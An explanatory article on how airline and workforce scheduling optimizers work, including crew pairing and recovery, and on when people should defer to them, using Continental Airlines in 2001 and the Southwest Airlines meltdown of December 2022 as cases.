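# What airline and workforce scheduling meltdowns show about humans deferring to optimization software

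## How scheduling software works and what deferring to it means

Airlines, shops, warehouses and school districts use optimization software to decide who works where and when. An optimizer, or solver, is a program that searches for the lowest-cost plan that satisfies a set of rules. The rules come from safety regulators, union contracts and the employer. The employer chooses what counts as a cost, usually wages and hotel rooms, and sometimes delays or staff preferences. Airlines adopted the method early. Flight crews are an airline's second largest operating cost (Anbil, Forrest and Pulleyblank, 1998, *Column Generation and the Airline Crew Pairing Problem*), so saving even a small percentage pays for a lot of mathematical work.

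Managers choose what scheduling software minimizes, planners review its output, and controllers repair the plan when bad weather disrupts it. When a schedule collapses, as Southwest Airlines' did in December 2022, people may have trusted the software too much, or they may have been unable to do the work without it. Telling which happened requires some knowledge of what the software computes.

### From timetable to roster

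An airline builds its schedule in steps, starting with the timetable. Planners then assign each flight a type of aircraft based on expected demand, and route the aircraft so that each one regularly reaches an airport where mechanics can service it. Next they group flights into pairings, which are sequences of flights that a single crew works, starting and ending at the crew's home base and usually lasting one to five days. Finally, the airline turns pairings into rosters, which list the duties and days off of each pilot and flight attendant. According to *Airline Crew Scheduling*, by Barnhart, Cohn and colleagues, airlines in the United States build monthly schedules that aren't yet assigned to anyone, and crew members bid for them, with seniority often deciding who gets which. European airlines often build each person's roster directly.

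Closer to departure, the airline assigns an individual aircraft to each flight. *Managing delay in tail assignment* (Baty and Parmentier, 2026) places this step about a week ahead at Air France, where it matters because two aircraft of the same type can burn different amounts of fuel. If a disruption occurs on the day of operation, the airline has to rebuild a workable plan for aircraft, crews and passengers, which is called recovery.

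Airlines take the steps one after another because the whole problem is too large to solve at once, but this raises their costs. The aircraft routes limit which crew pairings are possible, because a crew that changes aircraft needs time to cross the terminal and a crew that stays on board does not. Parmentier and Meunier (2017), in *Aircraft routing and crew pairing*, cite two estimates of what planning routes and pairings together would save, 1.6% and 5%.

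Shops, call centers and hospitals schedule in similar stages, but they start from a demand forecast instead of a timetable. *Staffing and scheduling under nonstationary demand for service* (Defraeye and Van Nieuwenhuyse, 2015) divides the work into forecasting demand, setting the number of staff needed over time, deciding how many people work each type of shift, and assigning employees to the shifts. Short-term updates may follow, which correspond to recovery at an airline.

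Kronos' *About Forecasting*, a help page for the company's workforce management software (which forecasts workload, builds shifts and records hours), explains how staffing needs are calculated. The program predicts business volume, such as the number of items going through the registers, from past weeks. It then converts that volume into work using "labor standards", such as four seconds to scan an item. If the forecast is 900 items in 15 minutes, scanning them takes 3,600 seconds, which requires four cashiers. The program rounds fractions of a person, applies any minimum or maximum the employer has set, and sends a headcount for every 15 minutes to a schedule generator, which picks the employees. Managers can edit the forecasts before then, but head office can stop a store from changing some inputs, such as its opening hours.

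The shop's plan therefore depends on a guess in a way that the airline's does not. In Kronos' own example, a store had 30, 10 and 74 customers between nine and ten on three successive Mondays, and the program must predict next Monday's number from those. *Staff Scheduling for Demand-Responsive Services* (2024) points out that planners also usually work out staffing needs without using any information about the available workforce. A store manager may know that the street will be closed on Monday, or that the only trained baker is about to quit. Such facts are private information, meaning information that the human has but that is not among the software's inputs.

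### The cheapest plan can leave out the cheapest pairing

The step that made airline optimization famous is crew pairing, and its formula is short. Give every legal pairing $j$ a cost $c_j$, and a variable $x_j$ that equals 1 if the plan uses the pairing and 0 if it does not. Then:

$$\text{minimize } \sum_j c_j x_j \quad \text{so that} \quad \sum_{j \text{ containing flight } i} x_j = 1 \text{ for every flight } i, \qquad x_j \in \{0,1\}.$$

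The middle condition requires exactly one chosen pairing to cover each flight. The last condition prevents the solution from assigning a fraction of a crew to a pairing. Mathematicians call this a set partitioning problem.

The working rules do not appear in the formula because the list contains only legal pairings. The rules are intricate. Anbil and colleagues report that at one large US carrier, a crew member flying up to eight hours within any 24 needed 540 minutes of rest before the next duty. The airline could shorten that to 510, but then the following rest had to last at least 630. Air France's collective agreements run to hundreds of pages.

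Pay has its own rules. A US airline typically pays a crew for the largest of three amounts: the hours flown, a fraction of the whole working day (five eighths, in the example that Barnhart and colleagues give), and a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the minimum is four hours, and take a toy airline with a crew base in city A and a single destination, city B, an hour away. Flights 3 and 1 go out from A at 08:00 and 11:12. Flights 4 and 2 come back from B at 15:00 and 18:12. Only four one-day pairings are possible:

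| Pairing | Crew's working day | Length | Cost in paid hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 11:12 to 19:12 | 8 h | 5 |
| {3,4} | 08:00 to 16:00 | 8 h | 5 |
| {1,4} | 11:12 to 16:00 | 4 h 48 min | 4 (the minimum) |
| {2,3} | 08:00 to 19:12 | 11 h 12 min | 7 |

The cheapest pairing is {1,4}, but choosing it leaves flights 2 and 3, which only {2,3} can cover, for a total cost of 11. The best plan omits {1,4} and uses {1,2} and {3,4}, for a total cost of 10.

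Suppose a crew scheduler sees only one line of that plan, the one for the crew on flights 1 and 2. That crew lands in B at 12:12 and waits there for six hours, even though flight 4 leaves for home at 15:00 with another crew. The wait looks like a mistake because the reason for it is in the rest of the plan. Moving the crew to flight 4 would save an hour's pay on this line but add two hours' pay on another.

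An optimizer is opaque because nobody can check the rest of a plan with several hundred flights, as anybody could with four. Even if the formula is public and every pairing is demonstrably legal, a person reading one line can't tell whether an odd assignment is clever or wrong. It may well be wrong. A six-hour wait caused by an out-of-date database entry looks just like one that comes from a correct calculation.

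### Too many pairings to list

The formula covers every legal pairing, and an airline of any size has too many to list. Each time a crew lands, the trip can continue with any suitable later departure from that airport, so the choices multiply. With ten possible onward flights after every landing, a trip of eight flights has ten million versions from one starting flight. Many of these break a rule or don't get the crew home, but plenty are legal. Anbil and colleagues counted about a million legal pairings for one fleet with 251 flights and 100 trillion for another with 773. The second fleet had about three times the flights and a hundred million times the pairings, though its count allowed four-day trips and the first allowed only three-day trips. Bus companies have the same problem. In the test data of *A Unified Column Generation and Elimination Method for Solving Large-Scale Set Partitioning*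 (2025), the number of bus trips grows in proportion to the number of routes, while the number of possible driver duties grows exponentially.

Solvers avoid listing every possible pairing by using a method called column generation, which treats the problem as a table with a row for each flight and a column for each pairing. The solver starts with a small set of pairings that covers every flight and finds the best plan using only those. It then uses that plan to calculate a price for each flight, roughly what covering the flight adds to the total cost. Next, it looks for a pairing outside the table that costs less than the combined prices of its flights. It adds that pairing to the table and repeats the process until no such pairing exists, which means that no missing pairing can lower the total.

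For the toy airline, suppose the solver starts with only {1,4} and {2,3}, which cost 11 in total. One set of prices that fits is 2 each for flights 1 and 4, and 3.5 each for flights 2 and 3. Pairing {1,2} costs 5, but its flights' prices add up to 5.5, so it is worth adding, and so is {3,4} for the same reason. Adding both lowers the total to 10. Prices of 2 each for flights 1 and 4 and 3 each for flights 2 and 3 now fit. At those prices, {1,4} only breaks even and {2,3} costs 7 while its flights' prices add up to 6, so the search ends. In a real problem, the solver looks for the missing pairing by treating each pairing as a path through a network of flights that starts and ends at the base. It uses shortest-path methods, which can rule out whole groups of pairings without examining each one.

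To get prices, the solver has to relax the last condition and allow fractions, so the answer may call for half of one pairing and half of another. To get back to whole crews, Parmentier and Meunier use the cost of the fractional answer as a floor, since no real plan can cost less, and the cost of any whole-crew plan as a ceiling. A pairing whose cost exceeds its flights' total prices by more than the gap between floor and ceiling cannot belong to a best plan. They put all the other pairings into the table and solve that smaller problem exactly, which took a few minutes even for Air France's largest cases. Commercial solvers process monthly schedules with tens of thousands of flights, according to *HeuriGym* (2025), a benchmark for optimization methods that language models write.

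A plan that a solver marks as optimal is usually the best possible, or close to it, as measured by the solver's formula. A person can hardly improve on the plan by that measure and can only add what the formula leaves out.

### When the plan breaks

If the toy airline is running its best plan and cancels flight 2 at four in the afternoon, the aircraft and the crew that arrived on flight 1 are both stuck in B. The crew was due to sleep at home in A and take flight 1 out again at 11:12 the next morning, but the next departure from B is not until 15:00. The next day's flight 1 therefore has no crew, although nothing is wrong with that flight and the weather in A may be clear. Every aircraft and every crew must start each task where its last one ended, a rule that de Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025) include in their recovery model in *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through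 Local Search*.

An hour or so earlier, controllers could have solved the problem easily by putting the crew on flight 4 as passengers, which airlines call deadheading. By four o'clock flight 4 has landed in A, and the controllers need a reserve crew for tomorrow's flight 1. The crew in B can at least work tomorrow's flight 2 home. If there is no reserve crew, flight 1 will be the second flight the controllers have to cancel.

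Recovery is thus a different problem from planning, even though much of the mathematics carries over. Planning takes weeks, while Barnhart and colleagues say recovery must be done in minutes. By then, crews have already used up part of their duty limits, the legal or contractual limits on working hours and minimum rest. A crew that could legally have taken an extra flight in the morning may not be able to by evening. Most airlines plan to tighter limits than the law requires and use the full legal limits when things go wrong. That margin is one kind of slack, the spare time or staff that a plan keeps to absorb disruption. The goal of recovery is also less clear, because controllers want to limit extra pay, spare the passengers and return to the original plan soon, and these aims conflict.

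Conditions can also change while people are working on a solution. Airways Magazine's *The Software Behind Airline Recovery* (October 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which controllers find a replacement for a late aircraft. Crew control must then confirm that a crew can legally fly it, dispatchers must assess the flight with the new aircraft, and ground teams need the new details. If conditions change during those checks, staff must check the proposal again.

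*Airline recovery problem under disruptions* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the common remedies: delaying or cancelling a flight, swapping aircraft or crews, calling on reserves, moving empty aircraft, and deadheading, which means flying crew as passengers to where they are needed. If one of two aircraft is running late, the punctual one can take the earlier of their next two departures and the late one the later, which may keep the delay from spreading. But a swap or delay that works for the aircraft schedule can push a crew past its permitted hours, or leave pilots with a type of aircraft they aren't licensed to fly.

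Much of this work is still manual. Earlier research cited in *Disruption Management in Airline Operations* (Rodrigues, Turoboś and colleagues, 2025) found that control centers tend to settle the aircraft first, then the crews, then the passengers, and that under time pressure they favor the first workable answer. Software can be faster. de Bruin and colleagues, working with KLM and its data, repaired aircraft and pilot schedules together within 30 seconds. Their passenger-related costs, such as claims, rebooking and hotels, were 40% lower than if the airline had let delays spread through the schedule. It is less certain how widely such results apply. Barnhart and colleagues expected the recovery models of the early 2000s to manage small and medium disruptions but thought that a snowstorm across several airports might need an entirely new approach. Even a fast recovery program starts from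 a record of where the crews and aircraft are, so if that record is wrong, the repaired schedule will be wrong too.

### Deference, dependence and override

Deferring to scheduling software means acting on its answer without changing it or checking it independently. This differs from depending on the software, which means being unable to do the work fast enough without it. A controller who rejects half of the program's proposals defers to it only partly, but may still depend on it and be unable to keep up when it stops. A store manager who posts the program's shifts for next week without reading them is deferring to the program, but doesn't depend on it if they could write the same schedule on paper in an hour.

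An override is a human change to, or rejection of, the software's answer, and it can make things better or worse. The crew scheduler who moves the waiting crew from flight 2 to flight 4 because the wait looks silly makes the toy airline's plan more expensive. But the same move may save flight 4 if the scheduler makes it because that flight's captain has just phoned in sick. The captain's illness was private information, while the look of a single line gave the scheduler no information about the plan. This suggests that a rough test for any override is whether the person had a fact that the software lacked.

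People can defer to the software at three points. The earliest, which is easy to overlook, is when managers set the objective and from then on accept any plan that scores well on it as a good one. Baty and Parmentier describe how cutting costs can conflict with avoiding delays at Air France. Lowering costs means flying the aircraft that burn the least fuel more often, which shortens the stops between flights, so one late arrival delays the flights after it. Airlines often respond by requiring a fixed buffer between flights, which is simple but can leave the solver with no plan that covers every flight. Baty and Parmentier instead add the expected cost of delay to the objective, with each extra minute costing more as a delay grows. Someone still has to decide what a minute is worth, and the solver then trades buffer time for savings at that rate throughout the schedule.

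The planned cost can be badly off without anyone noticing at the planning stage, because the solver minimizes the cost of a month in which nothing runs late. Barnhart and colleagues report that for large fleets, crew pay beyond actual flying time was below 1% of flying time in the plan but averaged 4% once the airline flew it. For smaller fleets, it rose from about 3% to 8%. Large fleets were more sensitive to delays because their plans had many tight connections.

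Planners can also defer to the software when they adopt a finished plan. They do so if they judge the plan only by its planned cost, even if a committee approves it. They have time to check it, often weeks, and the system that Anbil and colleagues describe included tools for changing its solutions by hand. Reading through the pairings one by one is a weak check, for the reason the toy airline shows. A stronger one is to simulate the whole plan with realistic delays and see what it costs then. Researchers had built such simulators for airlines by 2000.

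Most people picture deference at the last stage, when an operator accepts a single answer, such as a proposed swap for a controller or Tuesday's shifts for a store manager. The operator has the least time and the narrowest view at this stage, so a sound answer can look absurd. de Bruin and colleagues point out that lengthening a delay sometimes lowers the total cost because more passengers catch their connection. A controller who sees a late flight held back further, and doesn't know about those passengers, will want to override the decision. Rodrigues and colleagues count explainability among the barriers that have limited the use of recovery optimizers in control centers, so this kind of deference may be rarer at many airlines than people suppose. Even a controller who scrutinizes every proposal has only the reserve crews that earlier decisions left in the plan.

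Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Psychologists have studied it in experiments, and it applies mostly when an operator has a particular piece of advice to accept. It is narrower than deference. A controller with three minutes to decide and a program with a good record may do best to accept the program's answer, which is deference without bias. If the screen places a crew in one city while the captain is calling from another, a controller who goes with the screen is showing automation bias. Most cases are less clear, because an opaque plan gives people little to check it against. Someone who accepts a bad schedule may have ignored a warning, or may have had none they could read in the time available, and the outcome alone does not show which.

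## Continental Airlines, 2001: crew recovery software that coped

Continental Airlines, then the fifth-largest airline in the United States, used recovery software during two snowstorms, a flood and the aftermath of September 11, 2001, and reported recovering quickly each time. CrewSolver, the program that reassigned its crews, came from CALEB Technologies in Austin, Texas. *A New Era for Crew Recovery at Continental Airlines* (Yu, Argüello and colleagues, 2003) describes these recoveries. All five authors had a stake in the program. Gang Yu ran CALEB, three others worked there, and Anna White worked for Continental.

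According to *Now Boarding*, a profile of Michael Argüello published by GE (Baron, 2019), a University of Texas professor persuaded Continental to pay for a prototype that would repair crew schedules automatically. Argüello, then a graduate student, extended the work to cover weather, airport closures and missing aircraft. Continental gave him its operations data and let him spend time with staff at its Houston operations hub, so he knew how they handled disruptions by hand.

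### How the software repaired a crew schedule

CALEB's patent, *Crew optimization engine for repair of pairings during irregular airline operations* (Yu and Song), describes an engine that keeps a record of every flight and every crew member. Each flight's record holds its scheduled, estimated and actual times and the people filling each crew position. Each crew member's record includes qualifications, assigned pairings, duty time so far and next time off. As updates arrive, the engine looks for open flights, which lack at least one crew member, and for broken crews, which can't continue their pairings because of a cancellation, a missed connection or a duty limit.

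When a user asks for a solution, one software engine proposes new routes and times for the aircraft, then calls the crew engine to check whether crews can support them. Both engines read the same stored records.

The crew engine tries the simplest repairs first. It starts by repairing each broken pairing separately, sometimes by having the crew skip some flights and rejoin its original sequence later. Next it tries swaps involving two or three pairings. Yu and Song report that these early steps fix a large portion of the problems, leaving only a few open flights. The engine uses a shortest-path method to link these into new pairings, covering as many flights as it can with as little deadheading as possible. It then assigns reserve crews to the new pairings. This approach avoids searching the trillions of pairings that make planning slow.

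In the earlier toy example, the airline cancels flight 2 one afternoon and strands a crew in B. Aircraft aside, the stranded crew is broken and the next day's flight 1 is open. The crew can skip flight 1 and work flight 2 home the next evening, while a reserve crew works flight 1 and can return from B as passengers on flight 4. Alternatively, the reserve crew can work both flights 1 and 2 while the stranded crew rides home on flight 4, arriving at 16:00 instead of 19:12. Both repairs cover every flight. The choice may depend on whether the airline is likely to need the reserve crew again that evening, or on how well the stranded crew slept.

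CALEB's engine produced several solutions for the user to choose from. GE later acquired the patent, and its current crew tool works similarly. GE Aerospace's product sheet *Network Operations Crew Optimization* describes schedulers comparing solutions across "what-if" scenarios, with crew pay, hotels and meals among the costs. A scheduler who picks from such a list still defers to the software's selection of options.

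CALEB Technologies (2001) promised new crew schedules in minutes, while most airlines took several hours to reschedule crews manually after a large disruption. This sales claim covered only the calculation, and getting an airline flying again took much longer.

### The disruptions of 2001

*A New Era for Crew Recovery at Continental Airlines* lists four major events: the nor'easters of December 2000 and March 2001, the June 2001 flood in Houston, the airline's home city, and September 11. Continental cancelled 500 flights on June 9 and another 100 the next day because of the flood, according to Aviation Week's *Continental Airlines resumed normal flight operations June 10 after a flash flood*. InformationWeek's *How IT Helped An Airline Recover* (2001) reports that the airline got back on schedule in eight hours this time, compared with the 72 it normally needed after one airport closed.

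September was harder because the whole network had stopped. On the day of the attacks, the control center's staff grounded the aircraft and logged where each one was. Some had reached their destinations, while others had turned back or landed en route. Experienced operations staff then planned the restart with pen and paper, although Continental had three recovery programs, one each for aircraft, pilots and flight crews. The staff had little experience with the programs and trusted their own methods more. "People always go with what they know best during a crisis," Janet Wejman, the airline's chief information officer, told InformationWeek.

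The manual effort failed because the problem was too complex. The IT department had intended its programs for the closure of a single airport, so the staff asked Wejman whether it could adapt them to reschedule the entire airline. The department made the changes quickly, and the programs rescheduled the fleet in 20 hours. Continental then used them to build a permanent schedule with 20% less flying. Each draft took a few hours instead of a few days, which cut a six-month project to two weeks.

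Operations staff estimated that the September rescheduling would have taken 250 people-hours by hand. That figure measures labor, whereas the 20 hours with the software was elapsed time. Thirteen people might have finished by hand just as soon if they could have divided the work, but recovery is hard to divide because each change to one crew or aircraft affects others. Skilled people who preferred to work by hand gave up and asked for the software, which is stronger evidence for it than the time estimate.

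InformationWeek credits Continental's own IT staff with building the programs, while Yu and colleagues credit CALEB. InformationWeek also says that the airline had used the programs only once before September, whereas Yu and colleagues count their use in the two snowstorms as well. Both accounts may be partly right about the earlier use if CrewSolver was running before the other programs were ready.

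Continental estimated that CrewSolver helped it save about $40 million in 2001, counting only major disruptions. For comparison, the airline was spending $180 million a year on information technology. The estimate depends on how slowly the airline thought it would have recovered by hand, because nobody could observe what the same disruptions would have cost without the program. The project won a 2002 prize from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. In INFORMS's *CONTINENTAL AIRLINES WINS BEST PRACTICES AWARD* (2002), the chair of the award committee praised the software's use in real time. The prize shows that specialists admired the work, but the $40 million is still an estimate.

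### Why relying on it worked

Continental depended on the software in September 2001, because its staff had tried to do the job without it and could not. This dependence did no harm, partly because the software had good data. The staff had located every aircraft before anyone ran a program, and Continental had spent five years connecting its computer systems. InformationWeek describes a layer of software called Airframe that linked the recovery programs to the airline's operational records. It also served a database of pilots' training and aircraft qualifications, and the website where pilots and flight attendants traded flights. When two pilots swapped trips, nobody had to retype the change into a separate crew program.

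The aircraft and crew tools also shared information. In Yu and Song's design, the crew engine could show controllers that an aircraft plan lacked crews before they adopted it. Southwest, by contrast, used separate tools for aircraft and crews in 2022.

Continental also had enough time for a 20-hour rescheduling job, because the attacks came on a Tuesday and flights didn't resume until that Friday. With every aircraft on the ground, the record of their locations stayed accurate while the programs ran. A snowstorm allows neither the time nor the stable data, since aircraft keep moving and crews keep using up their duty limits. In that respect the nor'easters were a harder test of the software than September 11, even though September 11 was the larger problem.

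Finally, people kept control of the decision. They chose when to use the programs, had them modified when the original design didn't fit, and could pick among solutions. How much this contributed is harder to judge, because the airline never ran the same disruption without giving staff those choices. Their first decision, to avoid the software, probably slowed them down.

The program's later history suggests that its mathematics can't explain the whole result. Southwest licensed CrewSolver in April 2001, and 14 years later GE was supplying Southwest's crew recovery software (GE, 2015). In between, CALEB's patent had passed to Navitaire, then to its parent Accenture, and then to GE. Accenture's *Navitaire Acquires Forte Solutions' Operations Management Software and Airline Customer Contracts* (2005) mentions a Navitaire recovery product named SkySolver. According to *Written Testimony of Captain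 Casey Murray* (2023), Southwest's employees used the same name in 2022 for their crew tool, a GE product. Southwest's tool therefore probably descended from CrewSolver, although two decades of revisions may separate them. Murray, who led the Southwest pilots' union and was highly critical of management, told the Senate that other airlines used the same GE product during the December 2022 storm without trouble.

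### Recovery software in 2025 and 2026

Airlines have long repaired aircraft, crew and passenger plans separately, and they now want to connect them, according to Oliver Wyman's *Airlines need more than new tech to cut disruption impacts*. GE Aerospace still lists aircraft recovery and crew recovery as separate applications, though the aircraft application takes crew costs into account. AIRS, a research system built by Rodrigues and colleagues, repairs aircraft and crew schedules together, then finds seats for passengers without changing those schedules.

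Lufthansa and Google have gone further, with a system that solves all three problems jointly, built in a project that began in 2019. Davies, Duque and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Support for Schedule Recovery at Lufthansa Group Airlines*, report that Swiss International Air Lines (SWISS), a Lufthansa subsidiary, uses it daily and that the group is extending it to its other airlines. This paper, too, comes from the system's developers and user.

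For each flight, the recovery program considers a set of candidates, each with a departure time, an arrival time and a type of aircraft. Separate solvers for aircraft, passengers and crews build plans from these candidates. A coordinating program then looks for the cheapest combination in which all three plans use the same candidates. If the plans use different candidates, it adjusts the candidates' prices and the solvers run again, much as in column generation for crew pairings. The recovery program nearly always reaches its time limit before it can prove it has found the best answer.

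The program can cancel any future flight, but at a large penalty. It can therefore always return some plan, even when one flight's data makes no sense, and controllers can use a strange cancellation to locate the error. Most of the project's work went into handling inconsistent records. About 20 developers spent four years preparing data and building screens for reconciling it, while five people worked on the solvers.

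Most of the savings come from a second program, the Schedule Optimizer, which can run overnight and reassigns aircraft over the next few days, mainly to save fuel. It had saved SWISS 8.5 million Swiss francs by January 2025. The developers added a penalty to stop the program from filling the most efficient aircraft's days with flights. The program now favors either a few spare minutes between flights, to absorb small delays, or a gap long enough for the aircraft to replace one that breaks down. The penalty discourages gaps of an hour or two, which are longer than small delays require but too short for a replacement flight. Davies and colleagues have not measured how much this improves reliability and rely mainly on controllers' accounts.

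Between January 2022 and January 2025, controllers at SWISS accepted 222,714 changes suggested by the solvers, or 26% of all the changes they made. They decided on the other 74% themselves. These counts are more informative than a savings estimate, but the 26% is not an acceptance rate, because it leaves out the suggestions that controllers rejected. Controllers also edited some proposals because they had information the system lacked, which justifies an override.

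Before the Schedule Optimizer, a controller spent a full shift preparing the next day's aircraft assignments, changed at most 20 aircraft routes, and usually took the first workable answer. The program regularly changes more than 100 routes over three days. A controller can hardly check that many one by one, so controllers defer more to the program as plans get larger, even if they approve every plan.

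Joint passenger recovery is newer. SWISS began using the passenger solver in February 2025, and the evidence for its value is so far one anecdote. When a long-haul aircraft needed unexpected maintenance, a project member suggested comparing the solver's plan with that of a controller who had more than ten years' experience. The solver's plan was over $200,000 cheaper according to the system's own cost model. We can't tell from one case whether that model left out something the controller knew.

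Other vendors cite bigger numbers but give less detail. In July 2026, a GE data scientist said three major US airlines use the company's network recovery solver but did not name them, according to CAPA's *Major US airlines use our network recovery solver software* (2026). The aviation technology company SITA claims in *New acquisition brings proven AI disruption recovery to airlines worldwide* (2026) that OCCam, a recovery program it had just bought, cuts disruption costs by up to 30%. In October, SITA also agreed to buy Flightscape. SITA says more than 90 airlines use Flightscape's flight planning, crew and control room software daily. Airways Magazine puts the purchase price at $500 million and expects the deal to close in the first half of 2027.

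SITA describes OCCam as "AI-enabled". According to IT Brief UK's *SITA buys Big Blue Analytics to boost disruption recovery* (2026), it considers aircraft, crews, passengers and maintenance together and gives controllers ranked options. Optimizers can do this without machine learning. The Lufthansa solvers that Davies and colleagues describe use integer programming and search, and no language model chooses the plan. SITA could later add predictive analytics and natural-language interfaces, which would help control room staff interpret large amounts of data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SITA acquires Big Blue Analytics to expand airline disruption recovery capabilities*.

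## Southwest Airlines, December 2022: how the crew schedule was lost

Southwest Airlines' crew schedule collapsed in December 2022, even though its crew software was probably a descendant of the program that had served Continental well in 2001. Southwest cancelled more than 16,700 flights between December 21 and 31, according to a securities filing by Southwest Airlines (2023). The U.S. Department of Transportation counted over 16,900 in *Order 2023-12-11* (2023), but its figure includes long delays and runs to January 2. The disruption affected about two million passengers. Southwest estimated that it would cost about $825 million, according to The Air Current's *Southwest Airlines and the anatomy of an IT meltdown* (2023).

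Winter Storm Elliott, which started the disruption, hit every large US airline. By December 28, Delta, American and United had largely returned to normal, while Southwest was cancelling more than 60% of the day's flights, according to Beene (2022) in *Southwest Air’s execs overwhelmed by winter storm*. Southwest still had aircraft, and pilots and flight attendants who could work, but it couldn't match them because its records of where the crews were had fallen too far behind.

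### Baker and SkySolver

Southwest handled flights and crews in different departments, with different software. In the airline's control center, dispatch supervisors decided which flights to delay, cancel or move to another aircraft. They used Baker, an in-house program that optimized changes to aircraft and passenger routings. Crew schedulers then used SkySolver, the GE product, to find pilots and flight attendants for the remaining flights.

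Deloitte's *Southwest Airlines Baker Group*, an admiring case study, describes how several supervisors worked with developers to build the Baker software, which they named after a late colleague, Mike Baker. Before Baker, working out one solution could take hours. Supervisors relied on instinct, and by default they ran every flight, however late. Baker let them compare the consequences of their options before deciding. In Deloitte's example, an aircraft needs an unexpected repair. Delaying its next flight would make 260 passengers miss connections, and the crew would run out of duty time one flight early, in the wrong city for its next shift. Cancelling that flight and the aircraft's remaining flights that day would delay 3,000 passengers by 20 minutes, but everyone would arrive.

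The supervisors learned to cancel flights sooner. Passengers had often received two hours' notice or less, and by the end of 2016 they were getting up to ten hours. Early notice also helps crews, who can take another trip if they hear of a cancellation at home. By the time they reach the gate, they have already used some of their permitted hours.

Deloitte's example takes account of the crew, which seems to conflict with the testimony of Murray, the pilots' union leader, that Baker "does not effectively account for crew requirements". Both may be right, because a program can show how one cancellation affects one crew without checking whether a whole plan has enough crews in the right cities. It can check the whole plan only if crew availability is among its constraints, and Murray told the Senate that Baker contained very little about crews. Southwest settled the aircraft schedule first,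 so the crew schedulers had to resolve any crew problems that Baker had not accounted for.

SkySolver also solved for pilots and flight attendants separately, and either solution could conflict with Baker's plan. A flight needs both groups, so assigning pilots to it is useless if its flight attendants are somewhere else. The Wall Street Journal's *How Southwest Airlines Melted Down* (2022) describes SkySolver as an off-the-shelf product that Southwest had customized and that was nearing the end of its life. The airline said the software worked well in more typical disruptions, including recent hurricanes and snowstorms.

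The pilots' union had complained for years that SkySolver's solutions made little sense. During the storm, it sent one pilot as a passenger from Baltimore to Manchester, New Hampshire, and back the next day, with no flight to operate in between. This may have been an error, or a reasonable plan to place a pilot in Manchester for a flight that Southwest then cancelled.

### December 20 to 23: the storm

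Southwest had reason to feel confident, having cancelled only about 70 of 26,000 flights over Thanksgiving. On Tuesday, December 20, managers told the pilots' union that Chicago Midway airport might close and that Denver would lose some flights, but they believed they had ample time to process the cancellations. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, Watterson (2023), the airline's chief operating officer, says the plan was to cancel flights in advance until hourly traffic fell to a rate Southwest had shown it could handle. According to Murray, the airline had no extra crew schedulers on reserve and offered overtime incentives too late.

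On Wednesday night, the weather in Denver was worse than forecast, with heavy snow, quarter-mile visibility and a temperature of -8°F (-22°C). The cold affected the hydraulics of the jet bridges and the fuel in the ground equipment, and the airline had too little deicing equipment. Unusually many ground workers were absent, and the vice president of ground operations declared a "state of operational emergency". Southwest cancelled almost its entire schedule at Denver from that evening until the morning of December 23, and at Midway from midday on December 22 until the end of December 23.

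Denver and Midway, Southwest's two largest stations, were also two of its eleven crew bases and home to 25% of its flight crews. Crews usually work three-day pairings, so one that can't leave Denver on Thursday may leave gaps in Phoenix on Friday and in Baltimore on Saturday, whatever the weather there. The crew can catch up with its pairing if schedulers find it a later flight, but that is harder when Southwest has cancelled nearly every flight at its base for a day and a half.

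By dawn on Thursday, December 22, close-in cancellations, which are made shortly before departure when the crew is already on duty or traveling, were rising fast. Crew schedulers had already built plans around the next day's delays, duty limits and rest needs. The new cancellations made those plans useless, and the schedulers started again.

By Friday, the weather had affected 90% of Southwest's routes. According to Murray, Baker produced a recovery plan that didn't match the available crews. Managers had also been using reserve pilots before pilots who volunteered for overtime, which saved money but left fewer pilots in reserve. They reversed this policy on Friday, too late to make much difference.

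Watterson nevertheless expected fewer cancellations on Christmas Eve, provided that nothing else went wrong. By late Friday, unexpected fog had stopped traffic in San Diego and a glitch had slowed refueling in Denver. Dallas Love Field was full of aircraft that the airline had parked there to relieve the northern airports, and it didn't have enough gates for them. In an update the next day, Watterson wrote that the disruption was "undoing all of the work" of positioning crews.

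### December 24 to 26: the crews

On Saturday, December 24, many crews were in the wrong city or taking the rest that safety rules require. Watterson later said that by this date a weather event had become a crew scheduling event. The crew schedulers told the dispatchers, who direct flights from the same control center, that they could take no more inquiries. Dispatchers began messaging cockpits to ask who was on board. One of them added, "It's a mess down here," according to KSL's *Southwest explains its meltdown to Congress*.

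On Christmas Day the weather was improving and competitors were restoring their schedules, but hundreds of Southwest flights were waiting for crews. Former crew schedulers came in to help with the phones. Bob Jordan, the chief executive, was following the airline's usual rule of continuing to fly, because operations normally recovered by the third or fourth day. That afternoon, Watterson thought the worst might be over.

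Planes without crews were also occupying gates that arriving aircraft needed. To prevent gridlock at several key airports, the airline cancelled more flights, which broke more of the crew plans. Southwest's leaders told The Wall Street Journal that several times they believed they had the problem under control, then met a new obstacle and cancelled more flights.

On Monday, December 26, Southwest gave up on repairing the schedule and decided to cancel about two thirds of its flights for the next three days. That night, Watterson told employees that aircraft were available but that the airline's technology couldn't match crews to them. Schedulers were matching them by hand, with pencil and paper by Murray's account, and Watterson told the Journal that "there just was not enough time in the day."

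### Why the schedulers could not catch up

Southwest normally cancelled flights in batches, well ahead of departure, which gave crew schedulers one large problem to solve and some time before the facts changed. In December 2022 it shifted to frequent late cancellations, and each one changed the facts behind the previous repair to the schedule. Watterson blamed the shift on poor communication between the control center, the airports and the crew schedulers. The shift may have mattered as much as the number of cancellations.

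In his Senate testimony, Watterson insisted that the crew software had kept running. Schedulers had fallen behind in recording changes, and without up-to-date crew assignments the software couldn't find crews for the flights that needed them. Suppose nobody at the toy airline has time to record that flight 2 was cancelled one afternoon, leaving a crew in city B. The record still shows that the crew flew home to A and will take flight 1 out the next morning. A solver using this record detects no problem with flight 1 and may give the only reserve crew to another flight. If a scheduler enters the cancellation at noon the next day, the solver can look for a new crew only then, 48 minutes after flight 1 should have left.

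Jordan gave much the same explanation in February 2023, when he told Axios that the technology was having to solve "problems that were already in the past". Murray testified that SkySolver "was never designed to look back". This step is one of the better-supported parts of the story because the union and the company agree on it, although they disagree about a great deal else.

A small shortage of schedulers can start such a backlog. Suppose, as an invented example, that 300 crew changes arrive every hour and the schedulers clear 240. The backlog grows by 60 an hour, so 720 changes are waiting after 12 hours. A change that arrives then must wait three hours. By that time the flight may have left, or the crew may have too few permitted hours left to work it.

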